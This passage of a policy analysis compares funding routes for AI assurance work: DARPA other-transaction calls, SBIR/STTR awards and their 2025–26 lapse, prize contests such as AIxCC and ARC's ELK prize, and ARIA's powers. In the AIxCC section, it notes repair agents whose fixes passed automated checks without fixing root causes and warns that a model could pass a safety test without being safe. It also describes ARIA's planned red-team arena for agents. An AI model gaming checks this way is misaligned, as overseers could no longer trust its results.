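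CLARA's planned start still came 93 days sooner after posting than AIQ's. Only 4 of those days came from a shorter application window, which was 66 days for CLARA and 70 for AIQ. The other 89 came from the time between the proposal deadline and the planned start, which fell from 155 days to 66. The comparison is imperfect because AIQ is a larger kind of program and offered several types of award, but it supports the view that the form of the agreement matters more than how quickly scientists write or read proposals.

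All of these are planned dates, so they show little about how fast DARPA actually makes awards. DARPA does not appear to have published when it signed CLARA's awards or how often AI Exploration met its 90-day target. Someone could probably work out both by matching each topic's posting date with the award records in the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's contract database.

### What the auditors found

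The evidence for the rest of the Defense Department is not much better. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found that the department had failed to track how long an OT typically takes, according to ExecutiveGov. It concluded that the Pentagon "lacks authoritative data that can be used to assess OTA effectiveness." (An OTA is an OT agreement.)

GAO's 2025 audit contains one estimate of time saved. Space Force officials said that a prototype OT for missile-warning software had cut two to three months from a selection process they expected to take five months. They attributed the savings to a streamlined process with oral presentations. The estimate comes from the people who chose the OT and covers one of 18 weapons programs, which GAO did not select to represent the whole department. It also covers only selection, and DARPA hopes to save most of its time after that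 stage.

GAO had far more data on money. The department committed $1.8 billion through OTs in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024. Prototype agreements accounted for $56.3 billion of the $62.9 billion it committed from 2021 to 2024. (The audit left out research OTs.)

Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon, all traditional contractors, were among the ten largest recipients over those four years and together received $8.2 billion, or 13% of the total. That is a minimum for traditional contractors, because others also received OTs and many work through consortia. A consortium is a group of organizations interested in one kind of technology, and a management company usually distributes the government's money among them. Four of these management companies were also in the top ten and together received $24.5 billion.

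The records often don't show who did the work. GAO checked 2,431 consortium records from 2023 and 2024 and found that 395, or 16%, wrongly named the management company as the performer. In a separate report to Congress, the department listed 48 ordinary production contracts that had followed from prototype OTs, but only seven of the 48 were ordinary production contracts. Officials blamed a missing field in their data request. An earlier GAO review had found that the department didn't systematically track which consortia received awards. In December 2024, Congress gave the department a year to set up a process for counting OT awards to small businesses and nontraditional contractors.

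### The case against OTs, and the replies

Critics worry most about oversight. Without standard audit rules, it is harder for the government to tell whether it has paid too much, which GAO lists as a risk. Program officials seem to agree when the sums are large. Ten of the 18 weapons programs planned to move to ordinary contracts for production, which officials said gave them more insight into costs. An earlier GAO review of 11 prototype OTs, reported by HSToday, found that a DARPA officer had awarded a $7.8 million agreement without the required higher-level review. Officials checked the agreement afterward and found no problem.

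At DARPA's request, the Institute for Defense Analyses interviewed companies that had used early OTs. According to Kuyath's summary of the draft study, none saw a significantly greater risk of waste or fraud than under a procurement contract. Some saw less risk, because milestone payments depended on technical progress and the companies had their own money at stake. The companies had received the awards, so their approval isn't surprising, and the second reason doesn't apply to a university that pays no cost share. For small awards, though, the cap is a good answer to the risk. If a team charges $2 million for work that costs it $1.5 million, the government overpays by $500,000 and may never know, but an audit thorough enough to prevent this would delay every award.

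Limited protest rights are harder to defend. A company that loses a procurement contract can ask GAO to review the decision. GAO generally does not review OT awards, although it will consider whether the agency was entitled to use an OT. Federal courts have heard some OT disputes, but how far their authority extends is unsettled. Supporters can reply that protests delay the winner's work, and that a loser in a small research call can simply enter the next one. I find that persuasive for an 18-month feasibility project, but less so where the winner could receive a large production contract without further competition. Only two of the 18 programs GAO reviewed planned to use that option, so the problem may be uncommon.

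The third complaint is that large contractors recruit token partners to qualify. About 94% of the department's OT money from 2021 to 2024 went to agreements that recorded significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, but the record doesn't include how much of the money that contractor received or whether it led the project. In four consortia that GAO examined, nontraditional companies made up 80% to 85% of the members and led about 50% to 60% of the projects.

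The law requires significant participation in the project but sets no minimum payment, so a partner that receives a small share of the money may still meet the requirement. A startup might, for example, contribute an algorithm the whole project depends on. Nobody can tell from the department's data how many of these partners contribute significantly and how many are included only to satisfy the rule. Token participation is less of a risk in the AI Exploration and Disruption Opportunity calls than in a billion-dollar weapons program, because a university or startup can lead a $1 million or $2 million project itself.

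### The April 2025 order and OTs in 2026

In March 2025 a memo from the Secretary of Defense made OTs the default for programs on the department's software acquisition pathway, a set of procedures for delivering software quickly. On April 9 President Trump signed an executive order directing the department to prefer OTs in its acquisitions more generally. He signed the separate order to rewrite the FAR six days later. Neither the memo nor the April 9 order changed the statutes, but they made an official more likely to have to justify rejecting an OT than choosing one.

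MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, points out in *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) that the order and later Pentagon directives call for OTs regardless of the type of project or company, but sections 4021 and 4022 of the law still require research or a prototype. MITRE suggests that Congress could widen the authority. A department may need that change to buy finished commercial software, but most AI assurance work is already research.

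OT spending has not jumped so far. GovWin IQ's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026) reports that defense spending on OTs for information technology held steady over those years. Across the federal government, the data company GovSpend counted $18.3 billion in OT awards in fiscal year 2025, slightly less than the year before and 2.3% of all federal awards. The order took effect halfway through that year, so figures for fiscal year 2026 will better show its effect.

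DARPA is using OTs in more kinds of call in 2026, though it did not need the order to start using them. The last known AI Exploration announcement closed in December 2025, according to SamSearch's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024), and the Disruptioneering announcement closed on September 29, 2026. DARPA's *Multi X Office (MXO) Office-wide Innovative Solutions Opening* (2026) invited proposals under sections 4021 and 4022 and a law on buying experimental equipment. DARPA's Strategic Technology Office has also used an Innovative Solutions Opening for ideas outside its existing programs. The biology office's version of the 30-day accelerated award, in a BAA that Grantable reproduces, now covers both research and prototype OTs.

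## Small-business awards as an entry route for AI assurance startups

A startup that answers a BAA or a Disruption Opportunity call competes with universities and large contractors, but two federal programs reserve money for small companies. Congress created Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) in 1982 and in 1992 added Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), which requires a research institution as a partner. Both programs provide funding without fixing the legal instrument, so an agency can make an SBIR award as a contract, grant, cooperative agreement or OT.

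Agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that spending for SBIR, and those that spend $1 billion or more must set aside another 0.45% for STTR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). An agency that spends $2 billion would reserve $64 million for SBIR and $9 million for STTR.

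The Defense Department has the largest of the 11 SBIR programs, and DARPA runs its own part of it. IARPA doesn't offer SBIR awards. The law exempts intelligence agencies, and only the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has chosen to take part, according to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026).

### Who can apply, and for what

SBIR applicants must be for-profit companies that are mostly American-owned and have no more than 500 employees. A nonprofit that evaluates AI models therefore can't lead an SBIR project, though it can work on one as a subcontractor. Subcontractors can do up to 33% of a Phase I project and 50% of a Phase II project, according to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). STTR gives research institutions a larger role, with a minimum of 30% of the work according to Zhang (2026) in *Congress Passes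 Small Business Research Reauthorization*. STTR would suit a university group with a verification method that partners with a startup able to turn it into software, but the two must first agree on who owns the results.

**Phase I** pays for a feasibility study. A startup might use it to check whether its software can find the weather conditions in which a drone's vision system fails. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Air Force paid about $50,000 or $150,000 for this phase, depending on the type of topic.

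**Phase II** pays for a prototype. The Air Force's Phase II awards ran from $300,000 to $2 million and lasted one to two years. The average Defense Department SBIR or STTR award in fiscal year 2023, across Phases I and II, was about $735,000. An agency needs a waiver from the Small Business Administration (SBA), which oversees both programs, to exceed the legal maximum for either phase.

Some companies can skip the first phase. The Defense Department may make a direct-to-Phase-II award to a firm that has already done equivalent feasibility work with money from outside SBIR and STTR. A startup that has tested its software for a commercial customer could qualify.

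Phase III has no SBIR or STTR money. It covers any later work that "derives from, extends, or completes" the earlier project and is funded by another source, such as a military program office. Because the firm has already won a competition for the underlying work, the agency can sign a Phase III contract with it directly, even if the firm has outgrown the size limit. For a startup, this may be worth more than the Phase I money, since no later contract on the same technology needs a public call or competing proposals.

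The company also keeps strong rights over its technical data, typically for 20 years. That makes SBIR attractive to a firm whose main asset is a closed evaluation tool, whereas CLARA and AIQ favored open-source software. The geospatial agency told the National Academies that it funds a company through SBIR when it wants the company to keep offering the product, and through an ordinary contract when it wants to control the technology.

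The National Academies rarely found evidence that firms went straight from Phase II to selling the military a product, although some sales may be missing from the incomplete records. Follow-on money was much more often for further research. This is less disappointing for an assurance company than for a maker of aircraft parts, because the assurance company may want to sell research.

### How long the awards take

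SBA's policy directive requires most agencies to tell applicants the result within 90 days after a solicitation closes, and recommends that they sign awards within 180 days after it closes.

In fiscal year 2023, the Defense Department met the 180-day limit for about 60% of awards on "conventional" topics, where the agency defines the problem, and 94% on "open" topics, where the company does. Weighted by the number of awards, the combined rate was roughly 74%. An earlier GAO audit put the department's rate at 65% for 2016 to 2021, lower than that of the civilian agencies.

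The gap was widest at the Air Force, which signed 98% of its open-topic awards on time but only 36% of its conventional ones. Officials attributed this to how the service organizes its contracting. AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, reserves periods when its contracting staff work only on open-topic awards, while the organizations that sponsor conventional topics have to issue those awards themselves, alongside their other work. The Energy Department, which also uses both kinds of topic, showed no significant difference in timing between them, so the wording of the topic probably doesn't explain the Air Force's speed on open-topic awards. GAO is also cautious about linking topic type to speed.

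The National Academies found that defense agencies often use cost-reimbursement contracts even for these small awards, and that this delays contracting. They recommended fixed-price contracts for both phases.

Even an award that meets the limit isn't especially quick. AIQ's planned start came 155 days after its proposal deadline and CLARA's came after 66, although those were plans and 180 days is an upper limit. The phases also add up. Suppose a startup signs a Phase I award 180 days after the deadline, finishes the work, applies for Phase II the same day and waits another 180 days:

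| Route | Phase I work | Days from first deadline to signed Phase II award |
|---|---:|---:|
| Air Force open topic | 3 months | about 450 |
| Air Force conventional topic | 9 months | about 630 |
| Direct to Phase II | none | 180 |

A direct award saves at least nine months, but the company has to find another way to pay for the feasibility work.

Late awards can also damage the research. Two companies told GAO that an agency had signed late without moving the start date, which left them less time for the work. One said this had probably lowered the quality of its research.

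### What happened when the Air Force let companies choose the problem

Before 2018, the Air Force's SBIR topics were highly specific. One was for a way to measure the health of "high impedance resistive materials." In May 2018, the Air Force added open topics, which gave no direction on technology. A company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need, much as a research team can under one of DARPA's office-wide BAAs.

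The Air Force ran both kinds of topic at the same time and with the same review process, so Howell and colleagues could compare them. Three evaluators scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force added up the scores and funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. A company just above the cutoff should be much like one just below it, so the award probably caused any later difference between them. Evaluators would have struggled to push a favorite over the cutoff, because they scored independently and the budget determined where it fell.

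The main analysis covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. It follows them until January 2023.

| | Open topic | Conventional topic |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the problem | Company | Air Force |
| Phase I award | about $50,000 for 3 months | about $150,000 for 9 months |
| Effect of winning on the chance of a later defense contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | no positive effect |
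| Effect on the chance of later venture capital | +12 points | no positive effect |
| Effect on the chance of a later patent | +8.9 points | no positive effect |
| Effect on the chance of further SBIR awards | none | higher |

These are large effects for $50,000. Only about 7% of firms in the sample raised venture capital afterward, so a 12-point increase is well above the average rate. The money alone can't explain the result, since the conventional awards were three times as large. Howell and colleagues suggest that winning an open award helps a startup show investors that a large defense customer is interested in what it is already building.

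Applicants to open topics were also more likely to have venture funding already (9.7%, compared with 2.3% for conventional topics) and less likely to have had defense contracts. Three further tests suggest that the open program did not do better simply because it drew more promising firms. The difference in results remained after controls for company age, size and field of technology. Conventional topics with looser wording led to more patenting than tightly specified ones. Winning an open award helped even firms that had earlier applied to conventional topics.

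The study has some limits as a guide for AI assurance. It counts any later defense contract the firm wins, even for a different technology. The results apply most directly to firms near the threshold, and one of the four authors worked for the Air Force. But the effects were relatively larger for firms outside the defense sector, which is encouraging for a company that mainly tests AI models for civilian customers.

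Congress was impressed enough to require every defense agency with an SBIR program to offer at least one open topic a year, starting in 2023. Smaller agencies have found this difficult because they received proposals their staff couldn't judge or had no use for. DARPA told the National Academies that it needed to "tailor" its open topics to limit the number of proposals and find suitable reviewers, so a DARPA open topic may be narrower than the ones in the Air Force study. Open topics are also harder to win. In 2023, the Defense Department funded 16% of open proposals, compared with 24% of conventional ones.

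### Following companies through the records

SBA's public database has no consistent identifier that connects a project's Phase I award to its Phase II award. Officials also often don't label Phase III contracts as such. Companies are easier to follow than projects, and Howell and colleagues give three examples.

| Company | Product | SBIR award | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aevum | Rockets launched from drones | $50,000, open, July 2019 | $4.9 million Air Force launch contract, September 2019 |
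| Ascendant Engineering Solutions | Gimbals (pivoting mounts) | $149,000, conventional, September 2016 | $7.5 million Air Force contract, February 2018 |
| Anduril | Military software and hardware | Open, 2019; its first federal contract | At least $756 million in defense contracts through 2023 |

None of these awards was for AI assurance, and all three are success stories, so they illustrate the route without showing how often it works. Aevum won its launch contract two months after receiving an award meant to last three months, so the SBIR research is very unlikely to have produced the technology the Air Force bought. If the award helped, it probably did so by introducing the company to the Air Force. Ascendant's 17 months look more like the sequence Congress intended, in which research leads to a product.

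An AI testing company could follow the same path with less hardware to build, but it would first need a military office that wants to pay for testing. A drone program, for example, may have a budget for drones but not for an outside firm to test them for faults.

### The lapse of 2025 to 2026

The SBIR and STTR programs depend on a law that Congress has to renew every few years. The previous renewal expired on September 30, 2025, and President Trump signed the next one on April 13, 2026. For the 195 days in between, agencies had research budgets but no authority to start new awards under either program.

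Companies with existing awards kept working and getting paid, so a startup in the middle of Phase II might have noticed little. But agencies stopped issuing solicitations and suspended selecting and funding new projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). As a result, a startup that had just finished Phase I could not receive a Phase II award.

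The interruption was longer than the 180 days in which agencies are supposed to review proposals and sign awards. At its 2023 pace, the Defense Department would have made about 1,700 awards in that time. The process also could not restart at full speed in April. If a new solicitation had closed 30 days after the signing and the agency had then taken its full 180 days, the first companies would have received agreements on November 9, 2026, more than 13 months after the lapse began.

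Erin Neal, a lobbyist who works with SBIR companies, told Zhang in March that her clients were "running on fumes." She said they couldn't easily switch to other defense funding, which often requires more mature technology. The lapse also strained universities' partnerships with small firms and made it harder for universities to plan for staff. According to Neal, the Defense Department began threatening in January to spend its SBIR funds on something else. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) explains that the new law let agencies carry unspent 2026 funds into fiscal year 2027. Much of the money should therefore turn out to be delayed rather than lost.

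DARPA's other funding routes did not need the lapsed SBIR authority. In February 2026, 133 days into the lapse, the agency posted CLARA, under which a small company with an idea for verifiable AI could apply for up to $2 million. For the five months after the government shutdown ended in November 2025, a startup's access to federal money depended heavily on whether its topic fell under SBIR or an OT call.

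### Do some companies live on SBIR awards?

The lapse lasted so long partly because senators disagreed about companies that win awards repeatedly. Critics call these companies "SBIR mills" and say they treat research awards as steady income and have little interest in selling a product. Between fiscal years 2011 and 2020, 22 companies received at least 50 Phase II awards each. They made up less than 1% of all winners but received 10% of the Phase II money.

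In 2022 Congress set higher performance standards for frequent winners, and only six companies failed them. Joni Ernst, who chairs the Senate's small-business committee, then proposed to bar any company that had received more than $75 million from the programs over its lifetime. Her opponents replied that agencies choose these companies on merit, and that a cap would shut out some of the best ideas.

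The National Academies largely side with the companies. They found that firms with more than 50 Phase I awards were more likely than less frequent winners to contribute to the defense supply chain. Many of these firms came from states with little venture capital. The military needs some things that have no civilian market, so a firm can serve it well for years and still look like a commercial failure. Universities, national laboratories and large contractors repeatedly win awards from other research programs without facing the same scrutiny.

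Those findings make it hard to dismiss frequent winners as useless. But capable companies tend to win both more SBIR awards and more contracts, so the comparison can't show whether the additional awards helped. The Air Force study handles that problem better, and its results partly support the critics. Winning a conventional award made a company more likely to win further SBIR awards, but no more likely to win other defense contracts, raise venture capital or obtain patents. The main sample excludes previous SBIR winners, but the results held when Howell and colleagues included all applicants.

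The evidence suggests that narrow topics encourage firms to depend on the program, even if many of those firms do useful work. If so, broader topics would be a better remedy than a lifetime cap. The problem is smaller at DARPA, where very few firms have won multiple awards.

### What the 2026 law changed

The compromise, the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), renewed both programs until September 30, 2031. It left out the $75 million cap and instead requires each agency to limit how many proposals a company can submit, beginning with fiscal year 2027. Agencies can set the limit per year, per solicitation or per topic, but must apply the same limit to every company. They can waive it for urgent topics, up to 5% of their topics in a year.

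How agencies set the limit matters more than the requirement to set one. A limit of ten proposals a year would force a frequent applicant to choose which proposals to submit, while a limit of one per topic would still let it apply to every topic the agency publishes. Neal told Zhang that senior defense officials intended to keep setting limits by topic. If they did, the rule will do little to reduce the competition that new AI assurance companies face from experienced proposal writers.

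The law also created Strategic Breakthrough Awards, which provide up to $30 million over up to four years to companies that have a working technology but can't yet get the military to buy it at scale. An agency must complete the contract within 90 days of receiving a proposal, half the time recommended for an ordinary award.

A company needs at least one earlier Phase II award and must match the new award in full with new private investment or other government funds. At the Defense Department, a fifth of the match must come from new defense money outside Phases I and II. The company must also have a senior acquisition official's commitment to include its product in the department's spending plans. For a $10 million award, a startup would need another $10 million, at least $2 million of it from the department. Finding that money and winning the official's support could easily take longer than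 90 days. The awards might suit a company whose testing software a military service already wants to use across its drone fleet, but not a small team still working on the underlying mathematics.

Other provisions could speed up ordinary awards. Agencies must develop simpler procedures and model contracts for all three phases, and contracting officers will receive training on Phase III. Companies can spend up to $6,500 of Phase I money and up to $50,000 of Phase II money per project on business and technical help, which now includes cybersecurity and checks for foreign involvement.

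Those checks have become stricter. Agencies must now examine a company's investors, licensing deals and business relationships in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. They must reject a company if they find a security risk that connects it to anyone on any of eight government lists, or if the evidence of a risk is mainly classified. They may reject it for any other security risk they consider serious enough. A rejected company can apply again in a later round, but agencies can decide how much to explain, and Wiley's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026) warns that applicants may not always learn why they were rejected. An AI startup with foreign investors would do well to review those ties before it applies.

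Earlier screening rules appear to have slowed the programs. The Energy Department notified 99% of its conventional-topic winners on time in fiscal year 2022 but only 66% in 2023, when new screening took effect. SBA officials blamed the screening for part of the delay. The Defense Department added to its own workload by screening every proposal, even those it did not intend to fund. It received about 16,000 proposals in 2023 and made 3,161 awards, so roughly four in five of the proposals it screened got no money. The National Academies recommended giving priority to proposals under serious consideration. The National Science Foundation already screens only those.

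## Prize competitions

SBIR awards, BAA contracts and OTs pay for work that an organization has promised to do. In a prize competition, the agency instead publishes the rules and the prize amount, teams do the work at their own expense, and the agency pays the ones that score best. Officials don't need to examine anyone's labor rates or accounting system, because they aren't paying for hours. That removes most of the negotiation, which would take about four months in AIQ's planned schedule. But entrants usually aren't paid until the research is done, and most never receive any money.

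### DARPA's legal authority

DARPA can use two prize laws. One, 15 U.S.C. § 3719 (*Prize competitions*), covers every federal agency. An agency must publish the eligibility rules, the prize amount and the basis for choosing a winner, and it can't announce a prize until Congress has appropriated the full sum or an outside funder has committed it in writing. The head of the agency must approve any competition that pays out more than $1 million in cash.

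Entrants waive most claims against the government for losses they suffer by taking part. In return, the government gains no rights in their intellectual property without their written consent. Under an OT, the two sides would negotiate those rights. An agency can still get many of the rights it wants by making consent a condition of accepting the prize money, as DARPA did in its AI competition.

The other law covers the Defense Department. Notes to the U.S. Code's *Prizes for advanced technology achievements* show that it originally gave the authority to DARPA's director and Congress transferred it to more senior officials in 2006. The prize can be a contract instead of cash, and the law treats the contest as a competitive procedure, so a winner could go straight to a procurement contract. In December 2025 Congress doubled the thresholds for an under secretary's approval. The current U.S.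 Code sets them at $2 million for a competition's total cash and $20 million for a single prize.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA used the government-wide law for its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from August 2023 to August 2025. Teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in ordinary software without human help. The challenge aimed to make that software more trustworthy, not the AI itself, and a team could win without being able to explain why its system worked. It still overlaps with AI assurance in its scoring, because the organizers had to measure how reliably autonomous AI systems did a difficult job.

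DARPA (2023) originally planned to fund up to seven small businesses through an SBIR solicitation, while everyone else competed unfunded. It extended the deadline, then reopened the solicitation in October. On December 13, it canceled the solicitation and replaced it with a contest for up to seven prizes of $1 million each, again only for small businesses. Under DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), companies submitted a one-page abstract and a paper of up to 20 pages. Feasibility and technical approach each made up 35% of the score, and the rules did not require a budget.

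These were legally prizes, but they rewarded a plan, so in practice they were advances. The rules give the dates up to the semifinal, and DARPA announced the final results on August 8, 2025:

| Event | Date | Days after announcement | Prizes |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Announcement | August 9, 2023 | 0 | – |
| Small-business contest opens | December 13, 2023 | 126 | – |
| Small-business contest closes | January 15, 2024 | 159 | – |
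| Small-business prizes awarded | March 18, 2024 | 222 | $1 million each to seven companies |
| Semifinal ends | August 11, 2024 | 368 | $2 million each to seven teams |
| Final results | August 8, 2025 | 730 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |

The companies received their awards 96 days after the contest opened and 63 days after it closed. CLARA, one of DARPA's fastest OT calls, planned to start work 132 days after posting. But the 96 days exclude the 126 days DARPA had already spent on the SBIR version. Counted from the original announcement, the companies waited 222 days, about the same as AIQ's planned 225. Teams outside the small-business track waited more than a year for their first prize.

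For the semifinal, the organizers planted flaws in five open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Program manager Carney put the total at 59 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA tested nearly 40 systems, which together found 22 of the flaws and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024). To accept the $2 million, finalists had to agree to release their systems as open-source software after the final, except for intellectual property they had owned before the competition.

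### Scoring the final

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the final in detail. Some of the authors competed in it. The seven systems ran unaided for about 143 hours on 53 software projects, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credits to spend. Systems earned points for four things:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---:|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
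| A repair that leaves the software working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on a flaw reported by another tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

An immediate repair earned 6 points and a last-minute one earned 3. The organizers also reduced a team's score on a project if too many of its submissions for it were wrong, by a negligible amount at 90% accuracy and by 13% at 40%. The penalty discouraged teams from submitting guesses, which would waste a software maintainer's time in real use.

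Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. Two security companies came next, Trail of Bits with 219.4 points and Theori with 210.7. Before accuracy penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits 220, so wrong submissions cost Theori second place and $1.5 million.

Together the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had first put the number of planted flaws at 70. It also counted 18 real, unplanted flaws, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Each successful task cost about $152 in computing and model use, excluding two years of salaries.

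The ranking is weaker evidence about the teams' methods, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether the systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori both scored well early and then nearly stopped scoring, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. A team in a prize final loses the points when its system crashes, whereas under a contract or other transaction (OT) agreement, a program manager could notice the crash, ask for a fix and keep funding a promising method.

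### Who can afford to enter

A team deciding whether to enter can make a rough calculation:

Expected gain = (prize × chance of winning) − cost of taking part

Seven of the 42 semifinalists reached the final. Each finalist received $2 million, and together they shared another $8.5 million, an average of about $1.21 million per team. A semifinalist with average chances could therefore expect about $536,000 in prizes.

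Suppose such a team has five engineers who cost $200,000 a year each. Four months of work before the semifinal costs $333,000. Finalists then spend another $1 million over the following year, but only one entrant in six gets that far, so the expected cost is $500,000. The table compares this team with a stronger one and with one that has won a $1 million advance:

| Team | Chance of reaching the final | Expected prizes | Expected cost | Expected gain | Result if it loses the semifinal |
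|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | 1 in 6 | $536,000 | $500,000 | $36,000 | −$333,000 |
| Strong | 1 in 2 | $1,607,000 | $833,000 | $774,000 | −$333,000 |
| Average, with advance | 1 in 6 | $1,536,000 | $500,000 | $1,036,000 | +$667,000 |

The average team roughly breaks even in expectation but has a five-in-six chance of losing $333,000. Samsung could easily absorb that loss, and a university can often rely on students and faculty whose salaries come from elsewhere. A startup with $500,000 in the bank would be risking two-thirds of its money. These stakes encourage strong teams to enter and weak ones to stay out, but only if teams can judge their own chances.

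Using AI models is another cost for competitors. The laboratory behind Shellphish, one of the finalists, used more than 10 billion OpenAI tokens in two years, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reduced this cost by each giving every finalist $50,000 in credits for the final.

An advance changes the decision much more, because the team in the table can no longer lose money. Four of the seven companies on DARPA's (2024) list of advance winners reached the final, compared with three of the other 35 or so entrants. The money probably helped, but government experts had picked those companies for their technical plans, so they might have done better anyway. Team Atlanta and Theori finished first and third without an advance.

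Limiting the advances to small businesses also affected who worked together. The security firm Zellic left Team Atlanta to compete for a $1 million advance, which it won, but it didn't reach the final. Its former partners later won $6 million. Two finalists with academic roots, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug, received advances through companies.

The arrangement was a good deal for DARPA, which paid $29.5 million in prizes and got months of work from 42 teams. If the 35 teams that missed the final each spent $333,000, their combined cost was about $11.7 million, of which the advances covered at most $3 million. A losing team kept its software, but it had spent months on engineering, compared with the few weeks an unsuccessful BAA applicant spends writing a proposal.

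### Which assurance problems suit a prize

A prize needs a test that organizers can describe in advance and score reliably. In AIxCC, the organizers planted the software flaws that competing systems had to find, so they knew how many each system missed. They wrote most of the flaws themselves so that the AI models couldn't have memorized the answers.

Some assurance problems have similar tests. In the taxiing example, entrants could submit images that make the network steer the aircraft more than two meters off the line, and organizers could test each one. A verification contest could require proofs that software can check. AIQ's target would also work, since organizers could withhold a set of questions and pay teams that predict a model's results to within 5%. In 2023, Congress ordered a prize for tools that detect or watermark AI-generated content, where organizers can know which samples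 came from an AI.

Even a good test can reward entries that don't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave the AIxCC flaws to two general-purpose repair agents. Of the repairs that passed every automated check, human experts rejected 38% from one agent and 46% from the other. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the software from crashing without fixing the cause. The experts needed a person-week to check each agent's repairs, which is feasible for 63 flaws but would be difficult for thousands. An AI model trained to win a safety prize could similarly learn to pass the test without becoming safe.

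Good tests also take time to build. More than 100 organizations worked on AIxCC, and the organizers still had to correct the rules after the semifinal. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a repair only if it had also found an input that triggered the flaw, which penalized systems that were better at repair than at discovery. DARPA (2025) published a scoring guide for the final in March, less than five months before the event, and AIxCC (2025) issued a revised version in June.

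Prizes are poorly suited to showing that a system has no serious faults. A contest can pay for each failure found, but if nobody finds one, the system may be safe or the entrants may not have been good enough. Prizes also don't suit problems where nobody yet knows what a solution would look like.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran a prize competition for ways to train an AI model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer, a problem ARC calls "eliciting latent knowledge." No automatic test was available, so ARC's researchers read each proposal and looked for a case where it would fail. They offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and received 197 proposals. In March they awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but the problem remained unsolved.

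That is still a reasonable outcome for the money. The average payment was about $1,400 per proposal, which might cover a few days of work, and entrants needed little more than time to think and write. But ARC was paying for ideas, so any idea that needed a year of experiments would have required other funding.

### ARIA's plans

ARIA has less experience with prizes. Its *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists two payments to Nesta, a British innovation charity, as "Prize Partner": £40,395.12 in January 2025 and £43,198.88 in March. The document doesn't name a prize. ARIA recorded the payments as a "functional system" rather than research funding, which suggests that they were for advice or administration, not prize money.

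Its main plan is the Arena, part of a £49.8 million programme called Scaling Trust. AI agents will deal with one another on behalf of users, and contestants will score points both for completing tasks and for obeying security policies. For instance, an agent might negotiate a purchase without revealing its user's budget. Other contestants can enter as red teams and try to make agents break their policies. This is much closer to AI assurance than AIxCC was, because the organizers test the AI's own behavior.

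ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) sets an initial prize pool of £8 million, with £250,000 a quarter for individual challenges and a £1 million grand prize each season. If every season lasts a quarter, as the roadmap implies, the pool would cover a little over six quarters. Anyone in the world can enter.

ARIA is also reducing the cost of entry, but differently from DARPA. It is offering £200,000 to £2 million per project to teams that build open-source tools, including basic agents that any contestant can use as a starting point. A small nonprofit could then enter without building everything itself, whether or not it would qualify for an advance. ARIA originally planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* page now lists early 2027.

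## ARIA's exemptions from procurement and freedom-of-information law

ARIA gets nearly all its powers from one short statute, the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022), whereas DARPA relies on separate laws for its OTs, small-business awards and prizes. The Act became law on February 24, 2022, and most of it took effect on January 25, 2023, under *The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 (Commencement) Regulations 2023* (2023).

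ARIA is also exempt from procurement law, which controls how most UK public bodies choose suppliers, and from freedom-of-information law, which lets anyone ask for those bodies' records. The government defended both exemptions as ways to cut bureaucracy, but only the procurement exemption removes a step between a funding decision and a signed agreement.

### What the ARIA Act does

Section 2 of the Act lets ARIA carry out research, develop and exploit the results, and share knowledge, or pay others to do any of these. It can offer grants, loans, prizes, investments in companies or any other financial support, and it can lend or give away property such as patents. For example, ARIA could give a university a grant to study ways of verifying AI systems, then buy shares in a startup that sells the resulting software, under the same section. It can also fund work abroad, but it must consider the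 benefit to the UK's economy, innovation or quality of life.

Section 3 allows ARIA to "give particular weight" to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. This makes it harder to argue that a failed project was an improper use of public money. The section permits a high appetite for risk but does not require one, although ARIA's chair writes in the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the Act mandates it.

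Ministers have limited control over what ARIA funds. The science secretary provides its money and appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive board members. Non-executives must outnumber executives on the board. The chair appoints the executives, and the science secretary can veto an appointment only on national-security grounds. Staff pay also needs the science secretary's approval.

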